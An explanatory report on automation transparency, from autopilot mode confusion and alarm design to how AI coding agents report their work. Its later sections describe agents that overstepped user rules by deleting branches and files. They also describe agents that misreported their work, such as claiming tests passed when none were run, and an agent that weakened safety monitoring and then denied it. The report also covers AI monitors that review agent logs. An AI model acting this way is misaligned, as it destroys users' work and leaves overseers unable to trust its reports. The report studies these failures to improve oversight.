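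The 12 aviation professionals in Sarter's focus groups, who included pilots, instructors and cockpit designers, had mixed views on announcing and verifying each change. Two pilots said a limited routine of this kind helped them stay aware of the system, but most of the group thought airlines had overdone it. One complained of so much talking that "you started to tune it out". Another described an airline that required an exact form of words when an aircraft was within 1,000 feet of its assigned altitude. Observers who rode along found that practically nobody used it.

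With 35 mode changes an hour, pilots could easily start calling them out without thinking. Some airlines have therefore cut down on call-outs. One now requires them only below 2,500 feet, when the crew is on an approach and has little time to correct a mistake. Others in the groups wanted to keep full call-outs for training, where an instructor can ask what each change means. Training seems the better use of call-outs, because a pilot can read "VNAV ALT" aloud correctly and still expect the aircraft to descend.

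Airlines could also teach pilots where to look. In a 2021 experiment by Lefrancois and colleagues, seven airline pilots got feedback on their own eye movements and saw examples from highly accurate pilots. Their monitoring and flying improved compared with seven pilots who got no help. The pilots were flying an approach by hand, so we don't know whether the same method would make pilots check the mode labels more.

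### What eye tracking can't measure

Eye tracking can overstate what pilots take in. A pilot's eyes may rest on a display while their mind wanders or they listen to a complicated radio message. Pilots can also miss something they are looking straight at. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999) in which people followed part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice an unexpected event in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Mumaw and Billman see a similar failure in the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a visual check did not reveal that the flaps were set wrongly for take-off.

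Eye tracking can also miss changes that pilots notice from the corner of the eye. Li and colleagues found that some participants who had hardly looked at the mode labels still called out the changes correctly. Pilots in the London flights may therefore have known about some of the 40% of changes they never looked at.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. Researchers can ask pilots to say what they see, hide the display and ask for the current reading, or test what they know about a mode. Each has a drawback. For instance, pilots who expect questions may watch the instruments more closely than on an ordinary flight.

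Pilots' actions may be the best measure of whether they took in the display, because a pilot who takes the right action has probably looked, noticed and understood. By this standard, the missed descent is better evidence than the false labels, since a pilot who understood "VNAV ALT" had a reason to act, and 16 of 20 did not act in time. The eye tracking helps show where they went wrong.

### Tests of other displays

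Woods and Sarter thought small adjustments to the existing labels would achieve little, so they asked for new kinds of display. They wanted these to draw attention to changes, show what will happen next and when, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining labels. The moving map already did this for the aircraft's horizontal path. The vertical path was harder to draw because the display would have to relate height to position and time.

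*Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a display Vakil built at MIT that drew the flight path from the side and showed the current mode, the modes expected next and what they would do. Airline pilots flew seven scenarios based on known kinds of mode confusion, including a failed altitude capture and an unexpected climb during an approach.

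The side-view display significantly improved performance in some scenarios and did no harm in any. It was not associated with better performance where another instrument already showed the relevant information explicitly. Pilots also understood what was happening better when they had the display. This fits the idea of observability well, because the display helped when pilots would otherwise have had to work out the information themselves.

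Li and colleagues moved the labels instead of redrawing them, putting them on the panel below the windscreen where pilots select modes. Pilots have to confirm the mode on the primary display, but pilots in Sarter's groups said that people tend to keep looking at the panel. The study recruited 25 people, only three of them commercial pilots, to fly a two-and-a-half-minute approach in a 747 simulator. Of the 19 who produced usable data, nine had the labels on the primary display and ten had them on the panel.

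Both groups looked at the labels about equally often, averaging 16 looks with the labels in the usual place and 17 with them on the panel. The average look was shorter on the panel, at 0.28 seconds compared with 0.34. Li and colleagues call this difference significant at one point and only a trend at another. They take the shorter looks as a sign that the labels were easier to read on the panel, but a short look can also be superficial. In Diez and colleagues' experiment, pilots remembered the labels they had spent longer looking at.

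Another group of researchers simulated a Boeing 777 display and put green borders around the values that the automation was controlling. A pilot checking the airspeed could see at the same time whether the automation was controlling it. Twelve pilots and eight aerospace engineers watched five scenarios with the ordinary display and with the borders, calling out changes in speed, altitude and mode. With the borders, their glances were shorter and they reported less workload, but their pupil size, another indicator of workload, did not differ significantly.

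These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not test whether the borders help people notice the unexpected. The participants knew that they had to report every mode change, and they only had to notice that the text had changed, not understand it. At San Francisco, the sign of danger would have been a missing border around the airspeed. Pilots have often overlooked missing indications, although they do look at the airspeed frequently.

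Boeing tried to make the labels themselves easier to understand. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing researchers designed a new flight guidance system with indications such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", which describe what the aircraft is doing. Seven modes covered the whole flight, including taxiing and landing, and the display previewed targets as pilots entered them on the panel. Similar labels improved the performance of trained pilots in Feary and colleagues' MD-11 trial, which is some evidence for this approach. The extra screen that Mumaw proposed in 2021 to interpret the existing modes had undergone only initial evaluation.

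Moving throttles can also inform a pilot through touch. One pilot told Sarter about resting a hand on them during approaches in Boeing aircraft. When the nose drops, the throttles start to move back, and the pilot feels this almost before seeing a deviation on any other instrument. This is one person's experience, and the cue works only if the throttles move. In the "HOLD" mode at San Francisco they stayed at idle, so a pilot touching them would have felt no movement as the speed fell.

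The side view has had the most success of these designs. Sarter reports that most advanced airliners now have a vertical display, though she describes it as a side view of the flight path, which is less than Vakil's prototype showed. The relocated labels, green borders and interpreter screen seem to have been used only in the laboratory.

### What certification rules require

In 2006 the FAA revised section 25.1329 of its airworthiness standards, which covers flight guidance systems, for the first time since 1964. Rosenkrans explains that it agreed the changes with European regulators. The rule now requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions between modes. A switch's position still does not count as an indication. Manufacturers must also design the system to minimize errors and confusion about its behaviour.

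Section 25.1302, a broader rule, covers the equipment a crew uses in the cockpit. Any system behaviour that matters to the crew's work must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.

Both rules demand more than the one the A320's labels met before the Strasbourg crash, because putting the right text on the display is no longer enough. But neither specifies how often a crew must notice a change or how a manufacturer should measure confusion.

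The FAA's guidance on the flight guidance rule describes mistakes that earlier designs had encouraged, such as confusing the speed and heading knobs because they felt alike, or setting the wrong kind of target with a switch that controlled several. It also recommends marking a mode's change from armed to active with an additional feature that attracts attention, such as a box or flashing for about 10 seconds.

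Boeing's displays already had such a box when the company's researchers estimated that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes. Li and colleagues object that the guidance acknowledges the problem but encourages a solution with known flaws, so manufacturers can get a design approved at minimal cost without developing a better one. This criticism seems fair, because the box is a familiar way to comply.

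Regulators have also made crews partly responsible. Sarter notes that US rules require the pilot who isn't flying to perform monitoring duties, and that 2022 FAA guidance recommends checking the mode labels carefully around any change in the flight path. Airlines can train pilots to make these checks, but the guidance lists high workload and distraction among the things that prevent pilots from making them.

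The guidance on flight guidance systems goes further on silent compensation, stating that a sound may be warranted when the autopilot has to hold a sustained correction in an unusual condition or is approaching its design limits. Some specialists call this warning "bark before bite". It is meant to let pilots take over before ice, an unbalanced fuel load or uneven thrust makes the autopilot disconnect by itself. Pilots can hear it without looking at the display, but the Comair crew near Detroit got no such warning.

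## How much an agent should say, and when

A warning that the autopilot was struggling might have helped the Comair crew. But every warning, even an unnecessary one, takes some of the crew's attention, so an agent that reports more can leave its supervisor less able to do the job.

Klein and colleagues warn that coordination can easily take too much effort, and they want machines to adapt to their operators' needs instead of the reverse. They also want agents to help manage attention. People who work well together mention only what a colleague needs to notice at that moment. An agent that reported every small event would make the important ones hard to notice.

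So even the advocates of openness don't want an agent to report everything. The difficulty is choosing what to leave out.

### Why a single alarm threshold is too early or too late

Designers usually make this choice by setting a threshold. An alarm sounds when some measurement passes a fixed value, and until then the crew hears nothing. Woods and Sarter call such alarms "not smart enough", because designers often set the threshold so that the alarm sounds too early or too late.

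An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an airline installs an alarm that sounds when the autopilot has used a certain share of its authority. The airline makes 10,000 flights. On ten of them a fault makes the autopilot's correction grow steadily from nothing to its limit. Five of these faults use up 15% of the authority each minute, three use up 30% and two use up 60%. On the other flights nothing is wrong, but gusts briefly push the correction past 40% on 1,000 flights, past 60% on 100 and past 80% on ten. A crew needs at least a minute's notice to deal with a fault, and:

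minutes of notice = (100% − threshold) ÷ share of authority used per minute

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Faults announced in time | Faults announced too late | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1% |
| 60% | 100 | 8 | 2 | 9% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

With the threshold at 40%, the alarm catches every fault in time, but 99 alarms in 100 are false, and crews would soon learn to ignore it. At 80% the alarm is believable, but crews get only 20 seconds' warning of the fastest faults. Moving the threshold only trades false alarms against late ones, because a gust and a fault can produce the same reading.

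Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes central monitors that show dozens of measurements for several patients at once, in wards noisy enough to mask critical alarms. A nearby emergency can take up all the staff's attention, leaving nobody to watch the monitors. AI decision aids can add to the workload. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, 76 of 87 comparisons favoured clinicians who had AI help, but systems that gave frequent false alarms left clinicians with more to check.

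Even a correct alarm can come at a bad moment. Woods and Sarter mention warnings that go off while the crew is dealing with a more serious problem, so the crew's first concern is to silence them.

### Stages, trends and patterns

Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that escalates gradually. In the invented example, a small mark could appear on the display at 40%, a written message at 60% and a sound at 80%. The crews would at most glance at each of the 1,000 unnecessary marks, and they would hear only ten unnecessary sounds.

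This works only if crews notice the early stages. In the simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, pilots did not look at the mode labels after 40% of the mode changes. A crew that missed both the mark and the message would be no better off than with the simple alarm at 80%.

Another possibility is to warn about the trend. Woods and Sarter ask how a machine could show that it is moving towards a limit, instead of only announcing that it has crossed a line. One way is to estimate the time left:

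time left = authority left ÷ rate at which the autopilot is using it

An alarm that sounded with 90 seconds left would give all ten crews the same notice. It would go off at about 78% for the slowest of the invented faults, 55% for the middle ones and 10% for the fastest.

The estimate is harder to make in practice. A gust also uses up authority quickly for a few seconds, so the machine has to monitor the rate for a while to distinguish a gust from a fault, and this delays the warning. Rates also change. On the China Airlines flight, the autopilot turned the wheel from 7 degrees to about 20 in 35 seconds. At that rate it would have reached its limit of 22.9 degrees about eight seconds later, but it took nearly 40. Underestimating the time left is safer than overestimating it, though a machine that often underestimates it will produce false alarms.

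Designers could also build a display that pilots can read at a glance. For example, a bar beside the attitude display could lengthen as the autopilot corrected harder, so that a pilot checking the bank angle would also see the size of the correction. The bar would need no threshold and could not raise false alarms, but it would help only if somebody looked at it.

Woods and Sarter warn against adding a new signal for each problem as it arises. Each one may be reasonable by itself, but the crew has to cope with all of them together. They suggest designing related signals as a set, then using data on how crews perform to adjust how strongly each signal attracts attention, when it appears and how much detail it gives.

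### Three levels of transparency

Much of the data comes from experiments outside the cockpit, in which people work with an automated agent while researchers vary how much its display shows. The researchers call this "agent transparency", meaning that people can see into the machine. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) prefer the term "apparency", because "transparency" can be mistaken for its opposite.

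Many of the experiments follow a scheme that Jessie Chen and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It has three levels:

- Level 1 shows what the agent is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
- Level 2 adds why, meaning the reasoning behind its plan.
- Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, often with an indication of how uncertain it is.

One experiment used a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. At level 1, the robot's display showed its remaining resources; at level 2, its priorities in following the squad; and at level 3, how its choices would affect its resources later. These levels closely match the three questions Wiener heard from pilots.

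*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested all three levels on people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. Every participant completed eight missions at each level. In three of the eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

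As the display revealed more, people made better decisions, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. They did not take longer to respond, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a heavier workload. In earlier research, transparency had improved decisions but required more time and effort.

However, the task suited transparency well. Participants had a specific proposal to judge, and good reason to judge it carefully, because the agent was wrong more than a third of the time. An autopilot makes no proposals, and it is right so often that pilots get little practice at spotting its errors.

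Skraaning and colleagues also doubt that the popularity of the three levels is justified. They found that designers had put the same kind of information at different levels in different experiments. They add that the increase in trust that Mercado and colleagues reported appeared only in certain parts of the data.

### Nuclear control rooms

The three experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) are among the most realistic tests of automation transparency because they used licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

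Two of the experiments involved automation that controls individual parts of the plant, including interlocks (devices that block an unsafe action) and automatic programs. In the more transparent version, the displays showed what the automation was doing beside the equipment it controlled, and crews also got spoken messages and separate displays for detailed monitoring. With this version, according to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, operators responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more abnormal readings, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex.

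In one of these two experiments, the messages reported only what equipment had failed, and the operators rated their awareness of the situation no higher than with the ordinary displays. In the other, some messages also gave the reason for the failure, and these longer messages did improve the ratings.

In the third experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson gave the crews an agent that was more like an autopilot. It carried out a whole procedure, starting up the plant from cold, while the operators watched and stepped in if necessary. In one version, the operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's own readings. The other version added two displays that showed the current step, the planned actions, the agent's history and any alerts.

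These displays showed almost everything a puzzled pilot might ask for, but crews who had them reached their goals no more often than crews without them. Workload and awareness did not differ measurably between the two groups, but the crews with the displays detected fewer abnormal readings and checked the state of the plant less.

The operators may have been watching the agent instead of the plant. In the earlier experiments, the new information appeared largely where they were already looking, but here it was on separate screens. This explanation would support Christoffersen and Woods, who want an agent's activity shown in relation to the process it controls. But the type of automation changed along with the displays, so we can't tell which made the difference. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to agents.

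### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, including those in the nuclear simulator. Transparency tended to help people who judged an agent's proposals, or who supervised an agent and took over when necessary. The evidence was weaker where people only had to watch. Workload increased in only two of the experiments, in one apparently because there was more text to read. Some people acted faster with the fuller display, but those in one task with several uncrewed vehicles took longer to respond to the agent's plans.

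The details suggest that the kind of information matters more than the amount. In one experiment, a robot reported what it detected and how it was turning. When it also explained that it was turning to avoid a collision, people's awareness of the situation did not improve, presumably because they had already guessed the reason. In other experiments, awareness improved and workload fell when an uncrewed aircraft told its operator which parts of the flying it could still manage and which it needed help with. The operator could not easily have worked this out. The message concerned the agent's capacities, one of the six things that Klein and colleagues want agents to reveal.

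Twelve of the 17 experiments behind these results tested people without relevant expertise, typically students, and some had as few as ten participants.

A meta-analysis can make up for small samples by combining the numerical results of many studies. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarizes one by Sargent and colleagues that covered more than 80 studies. Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. People were also more aware of the situation and relied on the automation more.

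*How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) is much less favourable. It collected 46 experiments and found "little evidence" that transparency is a principle designers can apply generally. A separate summary, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, describes an analysis of ten comparable studies. The analysis did not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

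Part of the disagreement between the two meta-analyses is over which studies belong together. A symbol for a robot's battery and a graph of a computer's reasoning both count as transparency, and Rajabiyazdi asks whether they are too different to combine. The larger analysis is a fair guide to whether showing more has tended to help, but a designer can't infer much from it about a particular display. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked whether researchers were leaving failed experiments unpublished, which would make the average look too good.

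Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students used a computer's advice to judge the condition of hydraulic parts. The computer showed how much each measurement had counted, the rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the advice.

Transparency may be especially unsuited to fast-moving tasks. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports an experiment in a constantly changing situation, where transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance. A pilot descending towards a runway also faces a constantly changing situation, whereas most of the experiments that favoured transparency let people consider one decision at a time.

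### Accepting wrong advice

A supervisor is there mainly for when the agent is wrong, and the results for those cases are discouraging. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments by the same research group on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions. With a fuller display, people accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the computer in general.

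A person's overall score can rise even when they catch no more of the computer's errors. In an invented example, the computer is right on 80 missions out of 100. With the simpler display, a person accepts 64 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making 76 good decisions. With the fuller display, the person accepts 72 correct recommendations and again rejects 12 wrong ones. The score rises to 84, but the person still accepts eight wrong recommendations.

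The design of the fuller display may be part of the reason. It graphed how the computer had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every factor the computer had used, such as rain. If the computer left out a factor, people had to notice the missing symbol to catch the mistake. The pilots also had to notice something missing when the flight management system erased their altitude limits. A display that listed the factors the computer had left out might have worked better.

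Other recent experiments found a similar pattern. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people decided with an AI's advice whether two photographs showed the same face. Showing them how similar the AI rated the faces, as well as its verdict, made them rely on it more but did little to help them reject wrong advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had no recommendation to follow, and those people did seem to study it more closely.

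The tendency isn't universal. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with more information accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. But a designer can't assume that a supervisor will examine an agent's reasoning critically, because seeing the reasoning may just make the agent more convincing.

### Pilots who did better with less

The best recent evidence for automation that is barely noticed comes from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues. In the experiment, 24 Army aviators handled four tasks at once on a computer, while a system estimated each pilot's workload and could take over part of the work. Sessions varied in whether the system displayed its state and reasons, and in whether it took over by itself or let the pilot choose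 whether to hand over.

The fuller display increased the pilots' workload, although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite, and the pilots were worse at managing several tasks at once and monitoring the systems. With the plainer display, they were better at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next. Choosing when to hand over also helped them keep track of the situation and rely on the system more appropriately. Vogl and colleagues advise designers to show little by default, ask for the pilot's consent before taking over, and provide explanations on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

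The result matters because the participants were pilots and the effect on workload was large. But the four tasks were much simpler than flying, and the display explained a system that was helping with them, so the result doesn't show that pilots would be safer without their mode labels. The Nagoya crew needed to know that pushing hard on the controls would not disconnect the autopilot, and knowing this would have been worth some extra workload.

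Some explanations take no attention during the task because people get them beforehand. Pharmer and colleagues asked 72 students to steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of an imperfect computer. They told the students in advance that its advice took account of the rules of navigation, such as passing behind the other ship. The students followed the advice more, and steered more safely, than those in an earlier experiment. But the computer in the earlier experiment had not used those rules, so the explanation may not be what made the difference. When Pharmer and colleagues instead displayed the computer's confidence during the task, it didn't help. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, another recent experiment, also found that confidence information didn't improve accuracy, although explaining the advice did help.

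### Who decides what is worth attention?

The two sides now agree on a good deal. Weiser and Brown wanted information at the edge of attention, and Woods and Sarter want displays that pilots can read at a glance. A bar that lengthens as the autopilot works harder would satisfy both. It resembles the string that whirled faster as the office network got busier. Neither side wants a machine that talks all the time. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on people working with AI, reports that users respond best to selective, well-timed explanations and that constant explanation creates friction.

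Weiser and Brown wanted the person to decide when something moves to the centre of attention. Klein and colleagues instead expect partners to direct each other's attention, so the agent must sometimes decide to interrupt.

In two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants request the fuller display on each mission. Participants did so only 41% of the time, even though it was free and appeared immediately. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Their decisions were no more accurate than when either display was fixed. In an earlier study, though, people who could request information decided faster than those who had to step through all of it, and about as accurately.

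Supervisors will also ask for an explanation only if they suspect they need one. The captain in the NASA climb believed that the autopilot would level off, and so would have had no reason to ask.

Leaving the choice to the agent has a similar weakness. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that explanations work better when something specific triggers them, such as a risky action or low confidence, but an agent can be confident and wrong. The agent that Mercado and colleagues used made its mistakes because it lacked outside information, and a low-confidence warning would not help if the agent had no sign that anything was missing. The original MCAS relied on a faulty sensor and had no other readings to compare with it.

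Designers make much of this choice years in advance, when they decide which events trigger a sound and which only change a label. In the Everglades crash, the crew were focused on a burned-out bulb and apparently missed a beep warning them that the aircraft had left its selected altitude. In hindsight, the beep should have been harder to ignore. It is much harder to decide what should happen when a crew is lining up with a runway in gusty weather and the autopilot has used 60% of its authority. The crew may not know how hard the autopilot is working, but it would have to alert them without any information about their other tasks.

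## AI agents that report on their own work

Norman imagined an autopilot that could remark, as a first officer would, that it kept having to correct for something. In 1989 nobody knew how to build one. Agents built on large language models can now write such remarks in plain English, and supervisors can reply. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, are the easiest to study because their users leave detailed records. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, sometimes for hours, and then writes a message about what it did.

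Much of what the developer knows about the work therefore comes from text the agent wrote. The developer needs to consider whether the agent's account of itself is true, a question pilots seldom had to ask about the autopilot.

### The pilots' questions in a coding agent

Most of what pilots wanted to know about an autopilot has a rough equivalent in a coding agent.

| What the supervisor needs to know | In an airliner | In a coding agent |
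|---|---|---|
| Target | The selected altitude, speed or route | The developer's request and the plan the agent wrote for it |
| Status | The active mode | The progress list and the stream of commands and results |
| Capacity | How much control movement the autopilot has left | The permission settings |
| Upcoming action | The armed mode | A command waiting for the developer's approval |

Products differ in how much of this they show. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) studied the coding agent Cline, which starts in a "Plan" mode, where it proposes an approach and may ask questions. The developer then switches it to "Act" mode to carry out the plan. Some other agents keep a task list and update it as they work. But in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found such a list in only about a fifth of the 5,851 recorded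 sessions they analysed.

Permission settings are the weakest match in the table. They show what an agent is allowed to do, whereas pilots needed to know what the autopilot was still able to do. Foster (2026) draws the same distinction in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, noting that an agent able to delete a database isn't necessarily authorized to do so.

A coding agent can also run out of capacity without much warning. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said that after 30 minutes or an hour, an agent had so much material to take into account that it started doing things nobody had asked for. Developers in the study had no direct way to measure this, so they guessed from signs such as a task taking unusually long.

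An airliner has about 25 modes, so a good course could at least describe them all. Foster explains that a language-model agent decides what to do as it goes, based on the goal, its memory and what it observes. Nobody can write a complete manual for such an agent. Designers can still simplify the permission settings and teach people how they work, but training can't help supervisors as much as it helped pilots, so they depend more on what the agent shows them.

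### Controls that did not cover what people thought

A developer who lets an agent run without approving each command relies on some limit to what the agent will do. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied what happens when that limit fails. Yan searched the public pages where users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI report problems, found 1,161 possible cases, screened 106 of them and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail.

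Only three episodes involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one, a Gemini CLI user had written rules against dangerous commands, including the command that deletes a branch (a separate line of work on a project). The tool listed 14 such rules as active. The agent still deleted a branch twice, because the software had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for that kind of command.

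In 17 episodes the control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool, and the agent was editing files another way. The agent corrupted a file, and the user noticed days later, after the damage had spread to the backups.

In five more episodes, users relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it. One user asked Gemini CLI to leave recent files alone and show a list of old ones before deleting anything, but the agent deleted thousands of current notes that had no backup. In the remaining five episodes, the user hadn't known that the agent or tool could do what it did.

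The 17 episodes closely resemble automation surprises in aircraft. They also show that a screen can mislead even when it displays a real setting, if another setting overrides it. Some Codex users had chosen full access with no requests for approval, but the software kept blocking deletions they had authorized because a hidden setting overrode their choice.

Stopping an agent didn't always restore control. One agent began making edits nobody had requested. When its user typed "STOP", it stopped editing but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. Users' interventions fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In several cases, users then had to work out which version of their work was real. For example, when some Codex users resumed a task, the screen showed an old point in its history,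 although the later work was saved on disk.

In 16 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. Yan found no report of a user noticing it before the action began, but this means little, because Yan included only episodes in which something consequential had gone wrong. That excludes cases where a developer spotted a bad command and refused it.

Yan also chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, without the planned consistency check, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is. The individual cases are stronger evidence, since other people had reproduced several of them.

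### What agents leave out of their reports

A mode annunciator displays a variable that governs the autopilot. Even the "HOLD" label on the Asiana flight was accurate, though it was easy to misread. But when a coding agent reports on its work at the end of a task, the language model writes the report like any other text, and nothing forces it to match what happened.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how well these messages matched. Their sessions came from developers working on their own projects, mostly with Claude Code. A session can leave three records: a plan and a final report, both written by the agent, and a log of its actions, recorded by the software around it. The researchers used a language model to break the plans and reports into steps and claims, then sorted the contents of all three records into the same six types of action, such as reading files, editing them and running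 commands.

On average, a report mentioned about one in 11 of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and developers don't want to hear about every file the agent opened. But the reports also gave little basis for working out the rest. A language model given only the report averaged 0.20 at listing the types of action the agent had taken, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These figures don't measure whether the missing actions were important.

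Where agents had stated a plan, they dropped about 28% of its steps. This was not a bad sign in itself, because developers were no more likely to change the code later if the agent had strayed from its plan. The trouble is that the reports tended to drift back towards the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored this drift as:

drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share that fits the log

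Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it did all three. The whole report matches the plan, but only two-thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33.

The median drift across all sessions was zero, but drift rose as agents strayed further from their plans. Part of this rise follows from how drift is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift can't be above zero. When an agent abandons its plan, drift can be positive but doesn't have to be, and it usually was positive in the sessions that strayed furthest. A developer is therefore most likely to get a misleading report when the plan is also a poor guide to what happened.

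Some reports contained unsupported claims. One agent wrote that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another said that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of a project, but the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew the sample from claims that simple matching had failed to settle, so the result doesn't measure how often agents report falsely. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more troubling case, in which an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

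Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that the software should flag any claimed result, such as a passed test, if the log contains no action that could have verified it. This would tie the agent's report to the facts somewhat as the annunciator's display is tied to them, at least for claims that can be checked against the log.

### How closely developers read

A developer who read the log and the code would catch many of these errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning.

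They relied on shortcuts instead. One said of an agent's work, "I don't go through it line by line." Several treated the plan as an accurate record of the work, which seems unwise when agents drop more than a quarter of their planned steps. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary and explanations.

Another developer, by contrast, read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on a full understanding of the code. Most participants had given their agents fairly small tasks, so there was less to miss by skimming than there would be after an agent had worked for hours.

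Catalan and colleagues watched four engineers use Cline, an AI coding agent, to write a script that searched a folder of Excel files. The engineers were careful while Cline planned, but their attention faded once it started working. Two looked away from the screen, and another said, "I'm not reading all of that". Afterwards none of the four could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

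Four people is a very small sample, and the number of functions hardly matters if the script works. It is more serious if an engineer doesn't know what the first function does, because they can't judge how the script will handle an unusual file.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed with a coding agent and people who used a chatbot. Agent users who reviewed each file understood the code better than those who accepted changes automatically, but not as well as the average chatbot user. The careful reviewers may have been better programmers to begin with. Agent users also understood the code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments, so an agent that explains every line may not be helping.

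### Checking a report against the log

A supervisor can check an agent's report against the log of the agent's actions, the reasoning the model wrote while working, or the model's internal activity.

The log is the best evidence of what the agent did, because separate software records each command as the agent issues it. It is less useful for learning why the agent acted or whether the result was right, and it can be very long. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people found basic logs cumbersome to check. An interface meant to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

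Another AI system can read the log for the developer. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such monitors find consequential choices that nobody had pointed out to the user. Part of their benchmark uses 100 real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor is given only what happened before the objection, and has to identify the choice the user should have checked and cite the evidence for it.

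Eight language models tried this with the original logs and cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions, depending on the model. When Sun and colleagues reorganized the logs so that each request appeared with the actions and replies that followed from it, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Long sessions were harder. For three of the models, average success with the original logs fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest.

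In another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 software projects. After each change, the software no longer did what its documentation described but still passed all its existing tests. For example, one program that should have accepted only exact answers began accepting answers with a similar meaning. A developer who treated passing tests as proof would have had no reason to question any of the 500 changes. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.56 out of 1 at locating the altered code, and between 0.41 and 0.71 when Sun and colleagues organized the evidence for them.

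None of the eight models was from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so newer monitors may do better. Sun and colleagues also added their review method to Codex for five research tasks. In one, the checks of an online service had passed only because the software reused a stored response and never contacted the service. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. This is promising, but five selected cases can't show how often the review would give developers false alarms.

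AI monitors can also overestimate how much of a report is supported by the evidence. In the hand check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the language model found support in the log for 66 of the 99 claims, while the human reader found support for 36. A developer who uses one model to check another's report may therefore accept claims that the log doesn't support.

### Reading what the model wrote while it worked

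Language models solve many hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can show why an agent did something and what it intends to do next. The model composes this text, just as it composes its final report. But if the model needs to write the steps to solve the problem, it can't leave them out without doing worse, so they are better evidence than a summary written afterwards.

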